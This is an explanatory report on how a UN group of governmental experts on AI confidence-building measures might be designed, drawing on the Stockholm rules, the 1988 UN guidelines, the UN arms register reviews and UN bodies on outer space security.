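# A United Nations Group of Governmental Experts on AI Confidence-Building Measures: Precedents and Design Choices

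## How a UN group of governmental experts works, and what confidence-building measures are

A group of governmental experts (GGE) is a temporary United Nations body of specialists nominated by governments. The UN General Assembly gives the group a fixed question and asks for a report, which the group usually adopts by consensus. A GGE on AI confidence-building measures would study how states could make their use of artificial intelligence, especially in their armed forces, less alarming to other states by sharing information or agreeing to take certain steps. The UN has set up such groups on arms transfers, outer space and cybersecurity, and the General Assembly has been debating military uses of AI since 2024.

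Confidence-building measures for AI respond to the worry that one government will misread what another's military systems do. A government can photograph a rival's tanks from orbit, but it has no comparable view of the software that steers the rival's drones or picks out targets. When something goes wrong, outsiders see only the result. Puscas (2022), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), described several such failures. For example, faulty navigation could carry a drone over a border, or an air defence system could fire at a harmless object. The harm depends on when the failure happens. A planning error may cause no trouble outside the army that made it, but a drone that strays into a neighbour's airspace during a crisis forces that neighbour to decide quickly whether it has seen an accident or the start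 of an attack.

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step that lowers the risk of states misreading one another's military activity, such as a notification, a data exchange or a hotline. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, a pair of telegraph circuits, is an early example. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a second report by Puscas, notes that the two governments used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. The report sorts CBMs into transparency measures, cooperation measures and constraints, and finds that states in multilateral talks have agreed on constraints less often than on the other two.

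CBMs do not address the causes of a conflict, and they need not limit what AI a state builds. Puscas (2022) listed the usual ways they fail: a state carries out only the parts it likes, uses the measure to deceive, or drops it after its domestic politics change.

### The Helsinki and Stockholm rules

The term entered diplomacy in 1975, when 35 states (the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania) signed the Helsinki Final Act. Among many other things, they promised to give 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres in Europe with more than 25,000 troops. Inviting foreign observers was optional. The Final Act was not legally binding, and its confidence-building measures extended only 250 kilometres into the Soviet Union, according to the history printed with the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and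 Disarmament* (1986).

The same number of states met in Stockholm in January 1984 to go further. For a year and a half, the Soviet Union and its allies argued for general declarations, while the NATO states argued for concrete measures. Agreement became possible only in late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union signalled that it would accept inspectors on its territory. The delegates had to finish by 19 September, so they stopped the conference clock that evening and adopted the text on the 22nd. The new rules covered Europe as far as the Urals and imposed greater duties for larger military activities.

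| Size of the activity | What the state had to do |
|---|---|
| 3,000 troops in an amphibious landing or parachute drop | Give 42 days' notice |
| 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks, in a division or at least two brigades or regiments | Give 42 days' notice |
| 5,000 troops in a landing or parachute assault | Invite observers from all the other states |
| 17,000 troops in other notifiable activities | Invite observers from all the other states |
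| More than 40,000 troops | List the activity in a calendar sent out by 15 November of the year before, or not hold it |
| More than 75,000 troops | Announce the activity a further year ahead, or not hold it |

Each notice followed an agreed form and gave the activity's purpose, dates and map coordinates, and the numbers of troops, tanks and artillery pieces. Each state could send two observers. The host had to transport them, brief them every day and take them to see the main units, but it could keep them away from restricted sites.

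A state that still had doubts could demand an inspection. The other state had to answer within 24 hours and admit a team of up to four people within 36 hours. The team then had 48 hours to inspect, on the ground or from the air. A dispute over whether the reasons for the inspection were good enough could not delay it. To prevent harassment, no state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state.

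These measures let states recognise routine military activity as routine. A surprise attack on land needs a large concentration of troops, and every participating state had now promised to announce such concentrations six weeks ahead. An unannounced concentration would stand out, and a worried neighbour could have people at the site in a day and a half. There was an exception for alert exercises, which commanders call without warning their own troops. States had to give notice of these only when they began, and to invite observers only if they lasted more than 72 hours.

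The U.S. Department of State text of the Stockholm rules allows observers to use their own binoculars. These were of some use because the rules covered tanks, troops and aircraft. Binoculars would reveal very little about a targeting program, which is one reason diplomats cannot simply copy the Stockholm rules for AI.

### The UN guidelines of 1988

The UN's general advice on CBMs comes from the UN Disarmament Commission (UNDC), a body of all UN member states that makes disarmament recommendations by consensus. The Commission took up the subject in 1983. *Guidelines on confidence-building sent by Disarmament Commission to General Assembly* reported that by 1986 its members had agreed on all but two points. Those two points delayed the text until 1988. The General Assembly then endorsed the guidelines in resolution 43/78 H, which the UN catalogues as *Review of the implementation of the recommendations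 and decisions* (1988).

The full text appears in the disarmament yearbook of the United Nations (1988). The central task of CBMs, according to the text, is to reduce the danger that states misunderstand or miscalculate one another's military activities. The risks to reduce include surprise attack and accidental war. The Commission considered a detailed universal model "obviously impractical" and advised states to fit each measure to the specific fears in a situation or region. It said states should define measures precisely enough to check whether others carry them out. They should normally begin with modest, largely voluntary steps and use the resulting trust to agree on larger ones, and no state should gain an advantage over another at any stage. The Commission thought one round of a measure would achieve little, because only consistent practice over time shows that a state is serious.

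The Commission left the choice of legal form open. States can make a CBM a treaty obligation or make it politically binding, as they did at Stockholm. A government that breaks a politically binding promise damages its reputation but breaches no treaty. If states follow a political measure uniformly for long enough, and come to believe that the law requires it, it may become customary international law.

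The guidelines also state that CBMs must be "neither a substitute nor a pre-condition for disarmament measures" and cannot replace verification, the checking of compliance with an arms agreement. Puscas's 2024 report records that a number of states have repeated this point in the talks on autonomous weapons.

The guidelines are not binding, but in 2015 a group of governmental experts on cybersecurity still advised states to take them into account when building confidence online (A/70/174). The Disarmament Commission had drawn on a study of CBMs by an earlier group of governmental experts when it wrote the guidelines.

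### The life of an expert group

A GGE begins with a mandate, a paragraph in a draft resolution that sets the question the group will address, how many members it will have, how long it will work and what it will produce. One or more governments write the draft and bring it to the First Committee, the General Assembly committee on disarmament and international security, whose yearly session opens in October.

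The wording of a mandate can limit what a group does. When the Assembly set up a group on tracing illegal small arms, it asked only whether an international instrument for tracing them was feasible. The 23 members agreed at their first meeting that they were not there to negotiate one, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *United Nations Groups of Governmental Experts (GGE)*. In June 2003 they recommended that states negotiate it. A mandate can also set a condition for ending the group early. BASIC (2013), a security think tank, described a "return clause" in the mandate of a group on fissile material, the nuclear explosive in warheads. The group would close if the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, agreed on a work programme that included treaty talks on the same subject.

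Under rule 153 of the General Assembly's rules of procedure, the Secretary-General must provide a cost estimate before the First Committee acts on a draft resolution that would require spending. The matter then goes to the Fifth Committee, which handles the UN budget. The United Nations' *Programme budget implications of draft resolution A/C.1/70/L.45* (2015) is an example of such an estimate for a cyber group. The sums are modest. The estimate presented in the 2024 session for a group of up to 25 experts on nuclear-weapon-free zones was $440,600, according to a United Nations press account.

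The full Assembly makes the final decision, often weeks later. On 1 November 2022, the First Committee approved a draft resolution creating a group on preventing an arms race in outer space, according to a United Nations press account. The Assembly adopted it on 30 December. Because the Assembly can decide by majority, a government can lose the vote on creating a group, then take a seat in it and block its report.

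The Secretary-General chooses the members. *UN First Committee Processes on Responsible State Behaviour in Cyberspace* (Kumar and Brown, 2019) explains the procedure for a cyber group of that year. States applied for a place, and the Secretary-General weighed the applications by region, experience of earlier groups and engagement with the subject. Applications closed at the end of January, and the successful states learned of their selection in mid-April. The resolution often sets a maximum number of members. For the study of nuclear-weapon-free zones, the Secretary-General invited experts from fifteen states, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

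A group on illicit arms brokering, the work of middlemen who arrange illegal weapons deals, illustrates the process from start to finish. The General Assembly created it on 8 December 2005 and gave it three sessions of one week each. The Secretary-General appointed experts from 25 states the following June. They first met in Geneva on 27 November 2006, chose Daniël Prins of the Netherlands as chair that day, and met twice more in New York, in March and June 2007. By the end of the third session, eighteen months after the group was created, they had agreed on a consensus report. NTI credits the report with the first agreed description of illicit brokering in small arms, which covered transport and finance as well as the deal itself.

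Those sessions are normally closed. States outside the group may get a briefing or an informal consultation, and the Assembly sometimes writes this into the mandate. For the 2019 cyber group, it asked for consultations with regional organisations such as the African Union, but Kumar and Brown pointed out that it provided no channel for non-governmental organisations.

The group must adopt its report by consensus, meaning that no member formally objects. Members can let through a paragraph they dislike, but any one of them can block the report. The cyber group of 2016–2017 ended with no consensus report, apparently because its members disagreed over how international law applies to cyber operations. More often, the threat of a block leads members to remove text during drafting that one of them will not accept. Participants at the BASIC roundtable saw a tendency in recent groups towards a "lowest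 common denominator".

A finished report goes to the General Assembly, which may endorse it, ask governments for their views or order more work. After a group on verifying nuclear disarmament finished in 2019, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on the report and, in the same resolution, created a second group of up to 25 participants to continue the work, according to the UNODA page on that group. The second group's report, the United Nations' *Final report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023), is 28 pages long and mainly summarizes the discussions.

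Neither the experts' recommendations nor the General Assembly's endorsement of them creates law. The Assembly's own role in disarmament is to make recommendations to member states or to the Security Council, according to NTI's *United Nations General Assembly*. Endorsement does not oblige a state to open a hotline or submit a form, but it adds political weight because a government that joined the consensus will find it awkward to disown the text later.

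### Whom the experts speak for

Governments nominate the experts, many of whom are serving diplomats or officials, and published membership lists tend to name countries. In practice, it is therefore safer to treat an expert's position as their government's. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group, described the 25 members of the 2019 cyber group as working in a personal capacity, which formally leaves each expert free to agree to wording without committing a government to it.

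The BASIC roundtable reached what it called a counter-intuitive conclusion, that closer government involvement may make a group less productive because members then come mainly to restate official positions. Specialists without instructions might agree faster, but on CBMs that their defence ministries had never accepted and might ignore. This is some reason to prefer government-instructed experts, even if they are slower, for measures that only governments can carry out.

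Members of an independent scientific panel, by contrast, sit as scientists, and their job is to say what the evidence shows. The TPNW Meeting of States Parties (2022), the conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, considered a paper proposing a scientific advisory group of this general type, to add to the parties' knowledge and give technical guidance on carrying out the treaty. Such a panel could tell governments how military AI systems fail, but it could not commit any government to reporting the failures.

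An open-ended working group (OEWG) has a set mandate, as a GGE does, but the main difference is that every UN member state may join. In late 2018 the General Assembly created one of each on cybersecurity, covering largely the same subject. The GGE had 25 seats, while the OEWG was open to any state and its mandate allowed for consultations with companies and civil society. Because more governments help shape what an OEWG produces, the result is harder for outsiders to dismiss. But when decisions require consensus, having more participants also means that more of them can object.

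The Disarmament Commission is also open to every member state, but it is permanent and its agenda changes over time. According to Reaching Critical Will, it meets for three weeks each April to deliberate and make recommendations. It spent five years on the CBM guidelines, which was not unusual. A compilation in the United Nations' *Review of the implementation of the recommendations and decisions* (1999) contains sixteen texts that the Commission had adopted unanimously since 1978, fewer than one a year.

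A GGE, by contrast, normally ends when it reports. A UNODA table from about 2019 lists five groups, on subjects from surplus ammunition to cyberspace, each with its own resolution and none scheduled to run for more than about two years. Such a short schedule suits a narrow question but is a poor fit for one that needs many years of work. *Verification in multilateral nuclear disarmament* (2018), the report of a January 2018 meeting where diplomats and specialists prepared for the first group on nuclear disarmament verification, noted this problem. It observed that the group would have three meetings in one year for a subject that would take decades, and advised it not to be too ambitious.

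CBMs pose the same difficulty, since contact lists go out of date and reporting forms need changing as weapons change. A single GGE can design such a measure, but it will have dissolved before anyone learns whether the measure works. One long-standing workaround is for the Assembly to convene a new group every few years, as it does for the UN's register of arms transfers.

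## The arms register and its recurring review groups

The UN Register of Conventional Arms is a public record of the heavy weapons that governments report importing and exporting each year. It is the closest precedent for an expert group that reconvenes on a schedule to maintain an information exchange. The General Assembly created it in December 1991, in resolution 46/36 L. Proposals for a similar register went back to the end of the First World War, but according to Chalmers and Greene, in *Developing the UN Register*, governments could agree on one only after the Cold War had ended and the Gulf War had shown what uncontrolled arms sales could lead to.

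Expert groups have been involved in the Register from the start. One group published a study of the idea in 1991, a panel of technical experts worked out the procedures in 1992, and governments submitted their first reports in 1993. Eleven groups of governmental experts have reviewed the Register since then, usually three years apart.

### What governments report

The UN asks every member state to report by 31 May how many weapons it imported and exported in the previous calendar year. UNODA lists seven categories:

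- battle tanks
- armoured combat vehicles
- large-calibre artillery
- combat aircraft, including armed drones
- attack helicopters, including armed drones with rotors
- warships
- missiles and missile launchers

Governments can add small arms and light weapons, such as rifles and small mortars, under a formula that diplomats call "seven plus one". A government that traded nothing can send a "nil" report. In a second, more optional tier, the UN invites governments to describe the weapons they hold and those they buy from their own factories. All of this reporting is voluntary.

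States have never agreed on a definition of an arms transfer. The 1992 panel offered guidance instead, and later groups reaffirmed it. UNODA's *El comercio de armas notificado en el mundo* (2023), a manual for the officials who fill in the forms, sets out this guidance. A transfer occurs when ownership and control pass to another state. If a country sends twenty of its tanks to a base abroad, neither it nor the host country reports anything. If it later sells those tanks to the host, both should report a transfer, even though the tanks have not moved.

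### Checking one report against another

Because a transfer has two parties, the UN can receive two separate accounts of it. A UNODA text quoted in *Citation(s) from the GunPolicy.org literature library* calls this "a built-in verification mechanism", though it says that not all reported transfers match.

Two governments can follow the register's rules and still report the same transfer in different years. The UNODA manual lets governments date transfers by their own national criteria, and invites them to explain those criteria but does not require it. Suppose country A ships 30 tanks to country B in December 2024, and B's army formally accepts them in February 2025. If A counts a transfer when the goods leave port and B counts it on formal acceptance, the tanks will appear in A's report for 2024 but not in B's until its report for 2025.

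Export licences can cause a different mismatch. A government that has no figures for actual deliveries may report the exports it authorised instead, and say so in its report. If it had licensed 50 tanks but delivered only 30, its report would include 20 tanks that never left the country.

A discrepancy is therefore weak evidence of deceit, but it gives a worried neighbour a specific question to ask the two governments. Often there are not two reports to compare. In 2024 only 35 governments reported exports of major weapons and only 32 reported imports, according to UNODA's disarmament yearbook, so many sales must have appeared in one report or in none.

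### What the review groups changed

*Group of Governmental Experts* (Ebo, 2024), the text of the latest group's opening session, illustrates how a review works. The chair, María Jimena Schiaffino of Argentina, planned three one-week sessions. The first would be close to brainstorming, and members would then volunteer to develop proposals before the second. After the second session they would take draft recommendations to their capitals, and at the third they would adopt a report by consensus. Outside specialists could present their views in informal sessions but had to leave the room before the formal meeting resumed.

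Each group is formally new, but much of its knowledge carries over from earlier groups, which partly makes up for the short life of each one. Schiaffino told the experts that they would not be starting from scratch and that Argentina had already chaired the review five times. Paul Holtom, a researcher now at UNIDIR, advised the groups of 2016, 2022 and 2024–25. William Malzahn of the U.S. State Department was in both the 2003 and 2016 groups.

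The table lists the review groups' main results since 1997. Many of the earlier ones come from two of their reports, United Nations (2003) and United Nations (2016).

| Review | What the group changed or recommended | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | A later deadline, 31 May; publication of any data on holdings and domestic production that states volunteer | |
| 2000 | A simpler nil form; regional workshops | Weapons of mass destruction |
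| 2003 | Artillery from 75 mm instead of 100 mm; portable anti-aircraft missiles | Changes to other categories; a higher status for holdings and domestic production |
| 2006 | Warships from 500 tonnes instead of 750; only transfers between UN members count | |
| 2009 | | A category for small arms |
| 2016 | Armed drones; a trial of small arms reporting; nil reports that last up to three years | A permanent decision on small arms |
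| 2019 | The "seven plus one" formula for small arms | |
| 2022 | A reference form for domestic production | A higher status for domestic production |
| 2024–25 | Further changes to the Register's scope | |

The reviews make small changes to the Register. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, considered the achievements of the 2003 review more significant than those of any earlier one, and the main ones were a lower minimum calibre for reportable guns and the addition of portable missiles. Annan expected the lower calibre to make the Register more relevant in Africa, and reporting on portable missiles was meant to help keep them away from terrorists.

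China stopped reporting in the late 1990s because the United States listed its own arms deliveries to Taiwan, which Beijing regards as a Chinese province. The 2006 rule limited the Register to transfers between UN members. Taiwan has no seat at the UN, so the rule excluded those deliveries, and China, a major arms exporter, resumed reporting in 2007. But the Register now omits arms supplies to Taiwan, one of the places where they cause the most alarm.

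The latest group also reached agreement. UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026) says that the General Assembly decided on 1 December 2025 to adapt the Register's scope in line with the group's report. Reporting small arms is still optional, a quarter of a century after the groups began discussing them. The vote on the resolution was 150 to none with 25 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). A separate vote on the resolution's sixth paragraph, which in the previous version had ordered the next review, drew 24 abstentions.

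### What they could not agree on

Some governments wanted the Register to cover nuclear weapons, the aircraft and missiles that carry them, and the material inside them. The group of 2000 accepted that transparency also mattered for weapons of mass destruction, but referred the question to the General Assembly because the Register covered only conventional arms. Arab governments in particular have resented the exclusion of nuclear weapons, since they import most of their heavy weapons and would be disclosing them while Israel's nuclear arsenal went unreported.

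Domestic production has been just as difficult to address. The Register's founders expected it to expand beyond transfers to include holdings and purchases from national industry. Mensah and Holtom report in *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* that every review group has considered giving reports on national production a higher status, but the only change any group recommended was the 2022 reference form. In 2024, only five states gave details of their purchases from national industry, and fifteen described their holdings.

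This makes the Register lopsided, because a country that buys its tanks abroad appears in the seller's report whether or not it submits its own, while one that builds them at home can add hundreds without any appearing in the Register. This fits the view of a member of the 1997 group, writing for the Acronym Institute, that the main obstacles to the Register's development were political and conceptual. A form for domestic production would not be hard to design, but large producers have little to gain from filling it in.

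Some governments also worry about how others will use the data. UNODA's manual presents it as a benefit that experts monitoring Security Council arms embargoes, such as the one on Yemen, have consulted the Register. According to a United Nations transcript of the First Committee's 2025 session, one delegation objected to this kind of use and gave it as a reason for scepticism about a wider Register. The group of 2000 had described the Register as a confidence-building measure and not a control mechanism, and a government that agreed to report on those terms might well feel misled if its report became evidence in a sanctions case.

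### The fall in participation

In the Register's first eight years, 149 governments took part at least once, the United Nations reported in 2000. The yearly number of reports peaked at around 125 for transfers made in 2001. The 2016 group expressed "serious concern" at a decline that began after 2008. Of the 193 UN members, 71 reported in 2024 and 75 in 2025. Schiaffino told the latest group in December 2024 that participation was at its lowest since the Register began. UNODA's yearbook, however, shows more reports in 2022–2024 than in the three years before.

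Most of the missing reports seem to be nil reports. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers*, nil reports made up an average of 59 per cent of submissions in 2000–2003 but 10 per cent for 2020. If about 120 governments reported in a typical year of the earlier period, roughly 50 had transfers to declare. The yearbook counted 69 reports in 2024, of which 61 declared transfers. By this rough estimate, the number of governments disclosing actual trade has not fallen. The largest exporters still report fairly consistently, and UNODA estimates that the Register captures about 90 per cent of the global arms trade by volume.

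The loss still matters because neighbours can learn something from a nil report. If nearly every country in a region reports, one government's failure to do so stands out, much as an unannounced troop concentration would have stood out under the Stockholm rules. When most governments don't report, nobody can tell whether one of them bought nothing, bought arms secretly or forgot the deadline. The 2016 group's remedy was the rolling nil report, which spares a government the paperwork for up to three years.

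In *UN Conventional Arms Register Falters* (2009), Abramson argued instead that many countries in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean took part only occasionally because the Register had no category for small arms, the weapons that concern them most. Later reforms allow a partial test. Governments can now report small arms alongside the seven categories, and 56 did so in 2024. Yet only eight African states sent any report that year, compared with 26 from the group of Western European and other states. The option has not brought African states back in large numbers, perhaps because it came too late or is too weak.

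Duplicate reporting may also discourage submissions to the Register. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, obliges its parties to file a similar report every year, and officials who have already filled in one form may not bother with a second. Since 2022 they have been able to tick a box that sends the treaty report to UNODA as well. Arms Trade Treaty figures show that parties forwarded 41 of their 70 annual reports in 2025, up from 31 of 80 in 2021. Those 41 would be more than half of the reports the Register received in 2025, so the voluntary Register now depends heavily on reports that the treaty requires. That source may prove unreliable, since the Arms Control Association found that a growing number of treaty parties prefer to share their reports only with other governments.

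### The report on military spending

The UN has run a similar exchange on military budgets since 1980. Governments can submit a detailed form, a simplified form or a single figure for total spending, an option added after a review group recommended it in 2017. Fewer governments take part than in the Register. UNODA received 57 reports in 2024, none of them from Africa. Only four governments used the single-figure option, which requires very little effort, so the effort of reporting cannot be the only reason governments don't take part.

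Military spending is a less contentious subject than arms transfers, and the Assembly renewed its resolution on it in 2025 without a vote. But when a government understates its spending, no other government has a matching record, as the other party to an arms transfer would. Outsiders must rely on published budgets and estimates such as those of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

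### How much of this suits AI

Military AI is more like the budget than the tank sale, because an army can develop a targeting program in its own laboratories and no foreign government will have a delivery record to compare. The army can also copy the program to a thousand machines overnight and change it the following week. Even where the Register touches on AI, it counts the hardware. An imported armed drone is one entry whether a pilot or software steers it, and a software update that lets it pick its own targets doesn't change the count. Schiaffino listed military AI among the challenges facing the latest group, but a register of physical objects has no obvious place for it.

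Cross-checking could still work for exported systems, because a supplier and a buyer could each describe the same product. For all other systems, governments in an AI exchange would have to provide their own descriptions, for instance of how they test their systems, and other governments would have to judge whether those were believable. Such reports would disclose information about domestic production, which three decades of review groups failed to make a regular part of the Register. This is the most discouraging part of the precedent, because governments that will not report how many tanks they bought from their own factories are unlikely to volunteer much about the software inside them.

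The administrative side of the Register would be easier to copy because it doesn't depend on counting shipments. An AI exchange could use an agreed form, a named contact in each capital, a small UN office that sends reminders, and a nil report for governments with nothing to declare. The Register's history also suggests including the nil report from the start and letting governments reuse reports they already write for other purposes.

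Scheduled reviews may be the most useful feature to borrow, since they allowed governments to add new weapons and bring China back into the Register without renegotiating the whole scheme. But the reviews were slow to respond to new technology. The United States first fired missiles from a drone in combat in 2001, and the review groups did not write armed drones into the Register's categories until 2016. AI systems change much faster than aircraft, so a group that met every three years would need some way to update its reporting form between meetings.

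## Outer space: transparency measures agreed, arms limits disputed

Governments have reviewed the arms register through one series of expert groups, but for outer space they have used several UN bodies, asking some for voluntary transparency measures and others for limits on weapons. Many of the same states took part each time, so comparing the results gives a rough test of how much a body's mandate affects the outcome.

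The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans states from stationing weapons of mass destruction in space, but not other weapons there or ground-launched missiles that hit satellites. Russia and China proposed a new treaty in 2008 and updated the draft in 2014. The draft would ban weapons in space and the threat or use of force against space objects. According to UNODA, the United States, Britain and other Western states have put more weight on political commitments that can be agreed soon.

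| Body | Question | Members | Outcome | Who objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group, 2012–13 | Which transparency measures could states adopt? | 15 | Consensus report | No one blocked it |
| Expert group, 2018–19 | What should a treaty against an arms race in space contain? | 25 | No consensus report | The official report names no one |
| Disarmament Commission, 2018–23 | How can states put the 2013 measures into practice? | All UN members | Consensus recommendations | No one blocked them |
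| Working group, 2022–23 | Which norms of responsible behaviour would reduce threats to satellites? | Open to all UN members | No report of any kind | Mainly Russia, with China, Iran, Venezuela and others |
| Expert group, 2023–24 | Same as in 2018–19 | 25 | Consensus report | No one blocked it |
| Working group, 2025–28 | How can states prevent an arms race in space "in all its aspects"? | Open to all UN members | Still meeting | |

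### The expert group of 2012–2013

In resolution 65/68, the General Assembly asked for a study of transparency and confidence-building measures (TCBMs), the UN's name for CBMs in space. The study was not to prejudice the Conference on Disarmament's talks on preventing an arms race in space, so a government could take part without giving up its position on a treaty.

The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures* (2013) lists experts from 15 states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Many were diplomats, but Britain sent the chief engineer of its space agency. Victor Vasiliev, a Russian diplomat, chaired the group. It met for three separate weeks between July 2012 and July 2013 and adopted its report by consensus. The experts recommended that states, voluntarily:

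- publish their space policies, including those on security, and report military space spending through existing UN channels
- share data on the orbits of their satellites, warn of possible collisions and register space objects with the UN
- announce launches in advance
- warn affected states about manoeuvres that could endanger other satellites, dangerous re-entries and emergencies such as a loss of control
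- avoid destroying satellites in ways that create long-lived debris or, if they consider it necessary, tell others beforehand and do it at a low altitude
- consider inviting foreign experts to launch sites and control centres
- consult one another to clear up ambiguous situations

Only the advice on debris comes close to a constraint. The experts also supported political commitments such as a code of conduct, and concluded that voluntary measures could form a basis for considering legal obligations. The Stimson Center's *GGE Report on Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures in Outer Space Activities* says that China and Russia endorsed the idea of a code for the first time, although they still did not support the European Union's draft. Supporters of a treaty could accept the experts' report by treating its measures as a first step, and opponents could accept it because it did not commit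 them to a treaty.

### How to judge a measure

The experts set three criteria for a proposed TCBM:

- It should be clear, practical and proven, meaning that at least one actor has already shown that it can be applied and that it works.
- Other parties should be able to confirm, alone or together, that a state is carrying it out.
- It should reduce the causes of mistrust, misunderstanding and miscalculation.

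They added a grid of questions beginning with who, what, why, when and how. Each question appears twice, once about carrying out the measure and once about demonstrating that a state has carried it out.

A warning before a risky satellite manoeuvre does well on this grid. The state that operates the satellite sends it to prevent a collision or a false alarm. Other states with radars and telescopes can check whether the satellite changed orbit at the announced time, and may also notice unannounced manoeuvres. A published military space strategy does less well, because outsiders can confirm that a government published it but not that its armed forces follow it.

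Requiring that a measure be proven protects states from schemes that sound good and fail in practice, but it also favours measures that some states already use. For a new technology, a few governments would have to try a measure before a group could recommend it. Confirmation would be the harder criterion to meet for military AI, because remote observation cannot detect a software update.

### What states did with the list

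Daniel Porras, then a researcher at UNIDIR, judged from reports to the Secretary-General that states had carried out relatively little of the list by January 2019. Ford (2020), then a U.S. assistant secretary of state, was more positive in *Arms Control in Outer Space*, writing that "responsible spacefaring powers" already announced launches, shared tracking data, warned of hazards and published their policies.

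Both accounts could be right. The 2013 experts noted that some states already did these four things, so the fact that states still do them is weak evidence that the report changed anyone's conduct.

Transparency was also weakest for the satellites that caused the most suspicion. Porras, in *Creeping towards an arms race in outer space*, described a manoeuvrable Russian satellite that approached commercial and military satellites during 2019. In response, France said it would explore putting lasers on some of its satellites, and Japan planned "guardian drones". U.S. satellites that could make similar approaches attracted less attention, partly because the public U.S. catalogue omitted them and the American companies that publish tracking data chose not to follow unlisted U.S. objects.

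Following the experts' advice did not always prevent harm either. In March 2019 India destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile at an altitude of about 280 kilometres, which fits the advice to carry out such destruction at low altitudes. Indian officials predicted that the debris would disappear within weeks, but according to Porras, 30 per cent of it was still in orbit almost a year later.

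The 2013 experts had suggested that the General Assembly refer their list to other UN bodies. The Disarmament Commission took it up in 2018, but political disputes kept it from meeting formally in 2019. According to the United Nations (2023), eleven states presented their national space policies to the Commission's working group in 2022, which was itself a small exercise in transparency. In April 2023, delegates went through the 2013 report section by section and revised the chair's draft several times. On 20 April, the working group agreed on 12 voluntary measures, which the Commission adopted and the Assembly later endorsed.

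The whole UN membership backed the Commission's text, whereas 15 experts had written the original. But some of the new wording was weaker. The experts had written that states should warn others of risky manoeuvres, while the Commission advised states to consider naming contact points to make such warnings easier. The Commission also made all 12 measures subject to national security considerations. It recommended training and technology transfer for states that request them, and closer supervision of private space companies. It also stressed the importance of concluding negotiations on a binding treaty, which Russia and China had long wanted.

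### Two groups on a possible treaty

In resolution 72/250, the Assembly asked a group of 25 experts to recommend "substantial elements" of a binding instrument against an arms race in space, including a ban on placing weapons there. The experts met in Geneva for two weeks in August 2018 and two more in March 2019, with Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota of Brazil as chair. They discussed definitions, verification and the right to self-defence, and considered several draft reports but agreed on none of them.

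The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on further practical measures* (2019) does not identify who objected to the experts' draft. The African Group made the draft public at the Disarmament Commission the next month, and the United States submitted a paper objecting to the publication of reports that lacked consensus. That paper does not prove the United States had blocked the draft.

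Western objections to the Russian-Chinese draft treaty are easier to establish. In October 2019 the British delegate called it too narrow and impossible to verify effectively, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Delegates Exchange Divergent Views on How Best to Prevent Weaponizing*. Ford argued that any satellite that can manoeuvre can ram another, and that one built to refuel satellites could also damage or capture them. A broad definition of a space weapon would therefore outlaw useful civilian technology, while a narrow one would miss real threats. He also saw no practical way to inspect thousands of objects in orbit. The draft would not stop Russia and China from adding to their ground-based anti-satellite missiles, lasers and jammers.

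The problem of definition that Ford raised is real, though he was writing for a government that opposed the treaty. An expert group made much the same point in 1993, writing that whether a space technology is harmful depends on how it is used. The complaint about ground-based missiles is weaker, since negotiators could widen the treaty to cover them. Pakistan's delegate called the draft a good starting point for talks. According to the chair's summary, some experts in the 2018–19 group held that existing law was insufficient to prevent an arms race.

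In December 2022 the Assembly created another group of 25 experts with the same task. The group first met in November 2023, when relations among the major powers were worse than in 2019. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on weapons in space introduced by the United States and Japan. Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained, according to UN Geneva (2024). Yet on 16 August 2024 the experts, who again included nationals of all five permanent members, adopted a report by consensus.

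The experts asked little of states. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 GA1Uni Study Guide* (2025), a guide for student delegates, reprints part of the report's summary. The experts identified areas for further work, asked the Secretary-General to circulate the report widely, and recommended that states examine it and continue to consider possible elements and measures. A government could accept these recommendations and still oppose a treaty.

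### The working group on responsible behaviour

Britain had meanwhile proposed a different approach, an open-ended working group on norms of responsible behaviour in space. The Assembly created it in December 2021, in resolution 76/231. Russia raised so many procedural objections at the planning session in February 2022 that the first full session had to be postponed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Delays UN Space Threats Group* (2022). Hellmut Lagos of Chile, a member of the 2012–13 expert group, chaired the working group.

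The main dispute was over the word "responsible". West (2024), in *The Open-Ended Working Group on Reducing Space Threats*, recorded that Venezuela called the concept subjective and China said it served as a political tool. India also worried about subjectivity, but offered alternative wording. Several governments feared that voluntary norms would replace a treaty. Others, including Egypt, Indonesia and Malaysia, thought norms could help build one.

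Russia also argued that many of the topics belonged to the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which does not discuss military activities. Such objections are easy to raise when several UN bodies work on the same subject.

At the final session, from 28 August to 1 September 2023, Lagos, the chair, moved the negotiations behind closed doors and gave up on a substantive report after three days. He then proposed a procedural report, which would record only when the group had met and what it had done. Russia, China, Syria, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela opposed even that. Russia's delegate said the group had ignored Moscow's positions, although the draft report mentioned the Russian-Chinese treaty proposal, according to Breaking Defense's *Russia spikes UN effort on norms to reduce space threats* (2023). The United States had offered to let the report mention "no first placement",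 a pledge not to be the first to put weapons in space, which it had long opposed.

Like Russia and its partners, the United States and Israel had doubts about the draft. The United States warned against rushed recommendations, and Israel considered many of them premature.

One constraint did gain support while the group was meeting, a pledge not to carry out destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. By 2023, 37 states had made the pledge, according to Raju's *Developments in space security governance*. A state could do so without anyone else's consent, but of the four states that had tested such missiles, only the United States had joined. China objected that the pledge did not cover the development, deployment or use of the weapons.

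### One group for both approaches

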